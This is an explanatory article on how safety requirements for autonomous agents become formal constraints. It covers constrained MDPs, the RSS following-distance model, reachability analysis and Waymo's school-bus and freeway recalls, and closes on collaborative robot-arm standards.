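# Safety requirements as constraints on decision-making agents: collision, speed, fuel, overheating, quality of service and user satisfaction

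## How a safety requirement becomes a constraint on a decision-making agent

A decision-making agent is a program that observes a system and repeatedly chooses actions in it. Such agents can steer cars, run the cooling of a data centre, allocate a mobile network's capacity, or pick the next video in an app. Engineers usually build an agent to maximize one number, the reward, over time. The reward might be distance covered, electricity saved or minutes watched. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind many of these systems, the agent learns its policy by trial and error.

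The people who run such a system nearly always also have a list of things that must not happen. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives examples from physical machines, which may have to stay below a certain temperature, keep a minimum battery charge, limit the force of their contacts or avoid moving obstacles. Other requirements protect the users of a service, such as phone users to whom a network has promised a certain speed. All of these requirements can be written as constraints in the same way. A separate number, called the cost, measures how far the agent is breaking a requirement or how much of an allowance it has used, and the cost must not exceed a set threshold.

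### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds cost functions $c_i(s,a)$ and a threshold $d_i$ for each. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem in its usual form:

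$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all random outcomes, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within every threshold. The policy must therefore satisfy each constraint, however much reward it gives up to do so.

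The cost can represent an event as well as a physical quantity. If it equals 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the run, then its expected total is essentially the probability of failure. A limit on the chance of a crash can therefore be written in the same form as a limit on fuel.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

When harm only subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward, enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take route A, which earns 10 and carries a 1% chance of a collision, or route B, which earns 8 and carries no chance of one. If the collision penalty is too small, route A still earns more on average.

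| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 per collision | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | A |
| Penalty of 300 per collision | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 | B |
| Collision probability at most 0.1% per trip | 1%, over the limit | 0%, within it | B |

The agent's choice of route changes at a penalty of 200, because 1% of 200 is the 2 units of reward that separate the routes. That threshold doesn't reflect how many collisions anyone is willing to accept. If delivery fees go up and route A earns 12, the agent chooses A again under the penalty of 300 (12 − 3 = 9), even though the collision risk is still 1% and the safety settings haven't changed. The limit excludes A however much it earns.

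Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, centre their case against fixed penalties in machine learning on the difference between a penalty weight and a threshold. A penalty weight sets how much of one quantity can be traded for another, while a threshold sets a level in units that an outsider can check. They add that thresholds aid accountability, because raising one visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning.

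Ramirez and colleagues also measured how hard it is to reach a required level by adjusting a penalty weight. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none brought it to 70%. A method that adjusts the weight during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, brought the average to 70% in 15 cases. Its accuracy there was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, though each extra try requires another full training run.

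For some tasks, no fixed weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol with a hub and two outlying regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each outlying region, and otherwise as much as possible at the hub. From the hub it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to the hub. A fixed reward for each visit cannot enforce these requirements. If visiting an outlying region brings less reward than visiting the hub, the agent returns to the hub every second step and spends only half its time in the two regions, when two thirds is required. If it brings more, the agent stays in one region for good. If the rewards are equal, every route scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that meets the requirements. Yet the agent can solve the constrained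 problem simply by tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two permitted moves.

Published research on self-driving cars shows how far off a hand-picked penalty can be. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions of ten papers in detail. For the nine that allowed the calculation, it compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. Even under the stricter one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, where real-world standards do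 not apply. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

Researchers keep collision penalties low because an agent that drives badly at first, and is penalized heavily for it, may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this reasoning and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties rather than hard limits for preferences, and for quantities with no meaningful line between acceptable and unacceptable.

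In the table above, the 0.1% limit selects route B only if it applies to each trip. The standard constraint limits an average, so an agent that may randomise can take route A on one trip in ten and B on the rest. Its collision rate is then exactly 0.1%, which meets the limit, and its average reward is 8.2, which is higher than B's. Randomised solutions like this are normal in the standard model. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to them with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But forbidding randomness makes the problem much harder. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. McMahan gives a fast method that comes close to the best policy for several kinds of constraint, though not for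 limits on a probability.

### The main forms of constraint

Whether the one-in-ten mixture counts as safe depends on how the designer formulates the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulations. The table lists them without discount factors and gives an invented example of each. Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the threshold.

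| Form | Condition | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | Trips use 5 litres of fuel or less on average |
| Unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}[\text{steps in unsafe states}] \le d$ | On average, at most one second per trip across the lane marking |
| Joint chance | $P(\text{any unsafe state in the run}) \le d$ | At most one trip in 1,000 includes a collision |
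| Expected instantaneous, changing limit | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ at every step | At each moment, speed averaged over many trips is within the limit for that moment |
| Certain cumulative | $P(\sum_t c_t \le d) = 1$ | No trip ever uses more than a full tank |
| Certain instantaneous, fixed limit | $P(c_t \le d) = 1$ at every step | The car never exceeds 120 km/h |
| Certain instantaneous, changing limit | $P(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ at every step | The car never exceeds the posted limit, which varies along the road |

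A cumulative constraint applies to a total or an average over a period, while an instantaneous constraint must hold at every step. The agent may break a chance constraint with at most a stated probability. The constraints in the last three rows must hold however chance events turn out, and Wachi and colleagues note that they usually bring more safety but less reward.

Limiting the average number of violations is different from limiting the chance of a violation. For example, two cars might each make 100 trips with 20 violations in total, where the first car has all 20 on one trip and the second has one on each of 20 trips. Both average 0.2 violations per trip, so any limit on the expected count either accepts both cars or rejects both. The chance that a trip contains a violation is 1% for the first car and 20% for the second, so a joint chance constraint of 5% accepts the first and rejects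 the second, which may be the opposite of what an owner wants. Some researchers therefore limit the average over the worst cases, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. Over the worst 1% of trips, the average is 20 violations for the first car and 1 for the second, so the second car ranks as safer by this measure.

The chance that a run contains any violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, because a run with several violations counts once toward the chance but several times toward the expected number. Wachi and colleagues use this to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to solve directly, with a limit on the expected number. The substitution is conservative. An operator who wants at most 1% of trips to contain a violation can guarantee this by requiring an average of at most 0.01 violations per trip, but that limit also rules out the car with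 all its violations on one trip, even though that car meets the 1% target.

A guaranteed limit on a total can also be treated as a special case of a guaranteed limit on each step. The agent tracks how much of its allowance remains, and that amount becomes the limit for the next step. For example, a car that may use 40 litres in total and burns 3 on the first stretch can use at most 37 on the second. Wachi and colleagues prove that this works whenever the amount used on a step cannot be negative.

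Refuelling breaks that assumption because it is a negative cost. A car could run out of fuel halfway through a trip even though its total for the whole trip, counting a later refuelling, is within the tank's capacity. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that require the running total to stay within budget at every moment of every run. They point out that a car cannot drive on expected or future fuel, and they prove that policies built for expected-cost or chance constraints can exceed such a budget by any amount. A policy that ignores how much of the budget it has already used must either hold back all the time or risk exceeding it. With two such budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard in general.

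### Three ways of enforcing a constraint

One approach turns the fixed penalty into a price that moves. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ on the cost. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and during training an algorithm keeps correcting the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price climbs while the cost is over the threshold and falls when there is room to spare. On the two delivery routes, take a threshold of 0.1%, a step size of 1,000 and rounds long enough to measure the true collision rate. The price starts at 0, so the agent takes route A, and every round on A adds 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9. After 23 rounds the price is 207 and the agent switches to B. Every round on B subtracts 1. From then on the price hovers around 200 and the agent takes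 A in one round out of ten, which brings the average to exactly 0.1%. Nobody had to guess the 200.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. The first 23 rounds all ran at ten times the permitted collision rate, which is tolerable only in a simulator. Adjusting the multiplier also never produces a single good policy, because the agent always takes A when the multiplier is just below 200 and always takes B when it is just above. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. The sequence of actions meets the constraint in the long run, but the policy left when the process stops may not. To fix this, they give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them after training.

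Multipliers also need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tests a popular variant that damps swings in the multiplier. In the simulated CarPush task, changing one damping setting from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8%. In a second task, CarButton, the rate was above 99% at every setting tried. *LOCU* (2026) finds that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the constrained quantities steadily near their thresholds. The wide tolerance that Ramirez and colleagues saw on their classifier does not seem to carry over to harder control tasks.

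A multiplier works on averages, so it doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, gives this as a reason for adding a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and changes any that would break a constraint. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a filter typically has a check on the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how to intervene. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) leaves safe actions unchanged. It replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it can certify, or uses the fallback if it can't find one. For a moving vehicle, the safety margin can be the room that would be left if it started braking now. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End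 Policies* (2026) gives the example of a filter that blends braking into the policy's command when this margin drops below a threshold.

Filters differ mainly in how they determine whether an action is safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists the established kinds, including shields that designers derive from formal rules, predictive filters that solve a small planning problem for each proposed action, and control barrier functions, which restrict how a system may approach its limit. All of them depend on knowing the state of the system, so a filter with an outdated or wrong reading of the distance ahead can approve an unsafe action even if its mathematics is correct.

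A set of constraints is feasible when at least one available action satisfies them all, but a system can drift into a state where no action does. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) defines a state as unsafe when every action available there could break the limit. An action that is harmless in itself can still lead to such a state a few steps later, so the paper's algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find which earlier actions to avoid. The algorithm also needs one known safe way of behaving to start from, because otherwise nothing could protect the agent on its first run. In many real systems, a fallback controller fills this role. This simpler, trusted controller takes over when the agent has no safe action, for instance by braking to a halt.

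The fallback can provide much of a filter's benefit. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter on a robot policy in simulation. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the filter lowered the success rate from 88% to 83%, but the share of attempts that were both successful and safe rose by 19.5 percentage points. A version with no fallback, which could only choose among the policy's own proposals, fell 9.5 points short of the full filter. The filter works by rewinding the simulator to an exact earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against relying on the fallback. They want the learned policy to respect the constraints by itself, with the fallback controller in reserve.

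### Four questions to ask of any constraint

Two systems may both have "a limit on speed" but have little else in common. The answers to four questions show most of the differences.

1. What does the constraint measure? An engineer can compute some costs exactly before the agent acts, such as the use of storage space. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, call constraints on these explicit. Others, such as a limit on network delay, are implicit: no formula links the action to the result, and the agent needs a model that it learns from data. Where direct measurement is impossible, designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one they care about, as when viewing time stands in for a viewer's satisfaction.

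2. Who set the threshold, and from what? It may come from a law, a hardware specification, a contract or a researcher's guess. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take their safety limits for granted and never write them down, and that old logs are a poor place to look for them because violations are rare. They mention one way round a doubtful number, which is to train a policy for a whole range of thresholds and let the operator choose after seeing what each would cost in reward.

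3. Over what period must it hold, and with what allowance? "No more than 0.2 violations" means one thing per trip and another per year, and an average, a probability and a guarantee each admit different behaviour. Where a system has several constraints, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend a separate count of violations for each, since a single total can hide one requirement that fails constantly among others that never do.

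4. What happens when the system cannot meet it? During training there is often a warning: Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier which never stops growing usually belongs to a constraint that no policy can satisfy. In operation the designer has to decide beforehand what gives way, whether that means handing over to a fallback controller, relaxing the least important limit or shutting down. Stopping is a good answer for a delivery robot. It is a poor one for a cooling system, because the servers go on producing heat.

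## A car keeping its distance from the car in front

The most basic safety requirement for a self-driving car is not to collide with anything. The most direct way to write this as a constraint is to give every collision a cost of 1 and set the threshold at 0. No car on a public road can be sure of satisfying this constraint, because other drivers cause collisions too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway with traffic on every side. If a neighbouring car swerves into it, it has no room to move away, and it could avoid such positions altogether only by staying parked.

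The constraint would also take effect too late. A car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If a stationary lorry blocks the whole road 30 m ahead, the car is certain to hit it, but the collision cost stays at 0 for more than a second, until impact. A safety filter that checked only for collisions would not intervene until the car had hit the lorry.

A designer could limit the probability of a collision instead, but test driving can't show whether a car meets such a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expect the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. They estimate that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the test would have to restart after every change to the planning software. In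 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that Waymo's robotaxis were covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, the test would take almost 290 years. Even an accident-free test would be weak evidence, because a system that averages one accident every N hours has about a 37% chance of completing N hours without one.

### The minimum following distance

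Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed constraining the car's own conduct instead. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and it should avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

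The rule against hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum following distance. In the model's worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to react, may still be speeding up in that time, and then brakes less sharply than the car in front. The gap must be long enough for both cars to stop without touching.

Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $B$.

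During the reaction time the rear car covers at most $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. A car that brakes steadily at rate $b$ from speed $v$ takes $v/b$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/2b$. This gives the braking distance of each car. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, which makes room for the car behind, so its braking distance is subtracted:

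$$d_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\Big)$$

The table shows this calculation for two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time at the starting speed | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
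| Extra distance from accelerating meanwhile | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Own braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Braking distance of the car in front | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum following distance | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Changing the assumed minimum braking rate in an emergency nearly halves the required gap, from two seconds to 1.1 seconds. The car must brake at least this hard, even if it can brake harder, so a designer who picks 6 m/s² has to be sure that the brakes, tyres and road will deliver it.

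### What the rule guarantees

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. It may accelerate at up to $a$ during the reaction time, then must brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction, showing that each safe period leads to another. The car starts from rest with a sufficient gap. Before the gap can become too short, it must shrink to the minimum, which the formula makes long enough for the proper response. The car therefore completes the response without contact and is either at a safe distance again or standing still. Unlike a ban on collisions, the constraint stays feasible while the assumptions hold, because a car that has kept to it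 so far can still brake in time.

The same holds with several cars nearby. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on choosing the duties carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

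*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following distances with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. It also translates the verified model into Python and runs it in a simulator, with monitors that report when the simulated cars stop behaving as the model assumes.

The guarantee covers only collisions that the car itself would cause by following too closely, and it holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than $B$ and does not reverse. Another driver can still run into the car from behind or from the side. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this restriction, on the grounds that no single car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. There would be no accidents if every road user kept to the RSS rules and the assumptions held, but some drivers are careless.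 Engineers use a similar sum of reaction and stopping distances to keep robot arms away from people.

### Disputes over caution, road conditions and sensors

One objection is that a cautious car blocks traffic. Raising $B$ makes the assumption about the front car's braking safer but increases the minimum distance. If $B$ is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the minimum distance in the example grows from 40 m to 65 m. Smaller increases also reduce how many cars a lane can carry. If all cars are 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 2,670 cars an hour with gaps of 22 m and about 1,590 with gaps of 40.4 m.

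Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should choose the numbers, because the numbers define what one driver may reasonably expect of another. The risk remains even if regulators set $B$, because the proof does not cover a front car that brakes harder than that.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the proof relies on physical quantities that vary and that a car can't know exactly. A car on an icy hill needs a far longer gap than one on flat, dry road, but few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. The paper also warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every car has followed the rules. For example, if the rear car in the table drives onto ice and can then brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is still on dry road, the minimum distance jumps from 40 m to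 95 m, so a rear car that was following at the old minimum is now 55 m too close.

The formula itself can also give too short a distance, because the original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s comes up behind a heavy lorry moving at 10 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 2 m/s². Without the reaction time, the formula gives a minimum distance of 31 m. But the gap shrinks by 33 m before the two speeds match, so the vehicles collide while both are still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* proposes a new distance formula for edge cases that the original analysis left out.

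RSS allows different parameters for wet, icy or snowy roads, provided the car can detect these conditions. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of nearby traffic, estimates the acceleration and braking limits from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving, to avoid needless caution. But drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so this method may underestimate how hard the car in front will brake in an emergency.

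Perception errors can also make the computed distance too short. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 16 m/s, the computed distance in the example is 40 m, but the necessary distance is 49 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object. If each misses a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, both will miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers can check each system's error rate against roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The combined rate is valid only if the failures are independent, and bad weather can affect several sensors at once.

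The standard IEEE 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, settles part of the dispute over parameters. It specifies which assumptions about other road users a developer must consider in each of a set of common driving situations. IEEE (2022), an overview from shortly before publication, shows that a car driving behind another road user requires an assumed upper bound on how hard that road user will brake. If there is also a vehicle behind the car, the developer must consider that vehicle's acceleration, braking and driver reaction time too. The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

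The standard doesn't provide the numbers. One developer might assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and another that it brakes at up to 10 m/s². If their own cars brake at 4 m/s², they would keep distances of 32 m and 45 m, and both developers would have considered the assumption as the standard requires. When IEEE prepared its overview, it knew of only two such figures in regulations. German rules let a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and United Nations rules for automatic lane keeping class any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Published measurements leave developers a wide choice. The pedestrian speeds that the working group collected include an average of 1.5 m/s at one kind of crosswalk and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a person running.

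A 2024 companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to determine suitable values. According to *WG*, the web page of the IEEE working group, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Computing the states from which a crash is still avoidable

The RSS distance is a simple case of a more general calculation called reachability, which finds all the states from which a car can still avoid a crash. The calculation works backwards from the crash, much as the algorithm of Shi and colleagues works backwards from its unsafe states. Suppose a car can avoid a stationary obstacle only by braking at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it can no longer avoid the obstacle once it is closer than 50 m, and at 10 m/s, once it is closer than 12.5 m. A designer can then require the car to stay out of the states where a crash is unavoidable,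 which it can always do if it starts outside them.

More complicated cases need a function that measures safety. Let $h(x)$ be a number that is negative when state $x$ is safe and positive when it is not. The reachability value $V(x)$ is the worst value of $h$ that will occur from now on if the car drives as well as possible and everything outside its control goes as badly as possible:

$$V(x) = \max\Big(h(x),\; \min_{u}\max_{w} V(x')\Big)$$

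Here $u$ is the car's action, $w$ is a disturbance such as a bump or a gust, and $x'$ is the next state. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the car can stay safe. Unlike a cumulative constraint, this formula depends only on the worst moment, because careful driving after a crash does not undo the crash.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too large. A car's motion near an obstacle involves at least six quantities, and a grid with 100 values of each has a trillion points. Other road users add a difficulty that RSS also faces, because a car that allowed for everything they could do could hardly move. According to the 2018 paper on comfortable trajectories, Althoff and colleagues deal with this by computing the areas that other vehicles can reach in the next second or two, leaving out moves that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash.

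In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn the function from data instead and use it to train an agent that steers round an obstacle on a slippery road. Full braking from 15 m/s takes about 38 m there, so a driver who sees an obstacle late has to swerve. A swerve that clears the obstacle can still make the car skid. The researchers therefore combine two limits in $h$: the distance between the car and the obstacle, both drawn as rectangles, and the point where the car loses sideways stability.

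Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car with a stationary obstacle ahead. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the data to about 4.4 million samples, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories. A neural network learned $V$ from these samples. As the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, the region the network marks as unsafe grows mainly along the road in front of the obstacle, as expected from the longer braking distance.

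Jiang and colleagues then trained the agent in simulation, treating the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The cost is 0 when $V$ is zero or less and rises to 1 as the state gets worse, and its expected discounted total must not exceed 1. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit and adjusts to the violation's size, accumulated total and trend. The agent controls only the steering, while a separate controller regulates the speed. In addition to the constraint, the method includes fixed penalties in the reward for hitting the obstacle or leaving the road.

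In the simulated test, the obstacle stood 40 m ahead of the car. The car had to pass it and reach the 80 m mark without leaving the road or turning too far. The researchers compared their method with two variants, one with a cost based only on the present moment and one with a standard multiplier.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
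| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.093 rad |
| Cost looks only at the present | 100% | 70% | 0.103 rad |
| Standard multiplier | 100% | 90% | 0.115 rad |

Reachability's benefit here was keeping the car under control after the swerve. It did not prevent any collisions, since the version without it had none either. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, so a single seed may account for a difference of ten percentage points.

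The team also tested the trained agent in the real car, at about 15 m/s on a low-grip surface with the electronic stability control switched off. Both the agent and a conventional planner and controller avoided the obstacle. The peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s with the agent, compared with 1.24 m/s with the conventional system, and the peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1. The agent also had a better safety margin as measured by the learned $V$, but it had trained on $V$, so the physical measurements are stronger evidence. The published comparison covers one manoeuvre with each system.

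The method does not provide the certainty of an exact reachability calculation, because the learned boundary is an approximation and the constraint limits an average. Jiang and colleagues list moving obstacles, traffic with several vehicles and uneven grip as future work.

### Posted speed limits

A posted speed limit avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The car measures its own speed, a map or a sign supplies the threshold, and the condition doesn't depend on what anyone else does:

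$$v_t \le v_{\max}(x_t)$$

The speed limit is an instantaneous constraint whose value changes from place to place. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, for example, it is 35 mph (15.6 m/s), according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car must start slowing before it reaches the sign, and it can work out where from the map. If it approaches at 20 m/s and slows gently at 2 m/s², it must begin about 39 m before the sign. Spacecraft approaching another craft can similarly have speed limits that depend on distance.

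Safe driving sometimes means going slower than the speed limit, by an amount that no sign specifies. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The Next Web (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the school, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

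### School buses, closed lanes and missing priorities

In Texas, a driver who approaches a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. As a constraint, the car's speed must be 0 from the moment it has stopped for the bus until the signals go off. This rule is almost as simple to state as a speed limit, but Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it, and the official records show why it was hard to follow.

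Waymo's recall filing of December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and explains the fault. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that was stopping or had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to clear the way. The features existed before the fault, which began after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the system calculated more often that the car was in the way.

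The software could recognise a school bus and stop for it, but it lacked a rule giving staying stopped priority over keeping out of the way. In effect, the requirement worked as a penalty rather than a constraint. Waymo's update, installed on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, gave staying stopped priority. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the earlier behaviour.

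Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 cases in Austin and asking the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo said it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. Even if their average record is better, the law applies to every encounter with a bus.

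An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a wrong answer about whether the rule applied. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

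In the latest official step on school buses, NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether a recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, and the agency has not yet determined why. Waymo replies that it has had no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). However, citations undercount violations. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

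Both kinds of failure also appeared on freeways. A July 2026 Waymo filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), concerns cars that could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. The possible causes it gives are that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or that it failed to recognise the construction zone.

In November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls on the same day, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and the other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the filings (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues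 double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

When Waymo filed, it had already fixed one of the two problems in software but had no final fix for the closed lanes, so it stopped all freeway trips nationwide. A car may fail to detect that cones or a police roadblock have closed a lane, but it can check from a map whether a road is a freeway. Waymo thus replaced a constraint that its software could not yet follow reliably with a stricter one that it could.

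## A robot arm working beside a person

Factories have traditionally kept robot arms behind fences and stopped them whenever someone opened the gate. A switch on the gate can enforce that constraint, but the fence rules out any job in which a person and an arm share a workbench. Industrial safety standards therefore include two rules for arms that keep moving while a person is close. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stay far enough away to stop before it reaches the person. Under power and force limiting, the arm may touch the person, but the force and pressure must stay below limits that vary by body part.

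### The standards behind the two rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) detailed both rules in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It supplemented ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, whose 2011 edition listed the methods with almost no detail. In February 2025 ISO replaced both parts of ISO 10218. The new Part 2 covers complete robot applications and, according to ISO (2025), includes most of the requirements of TS 15066.

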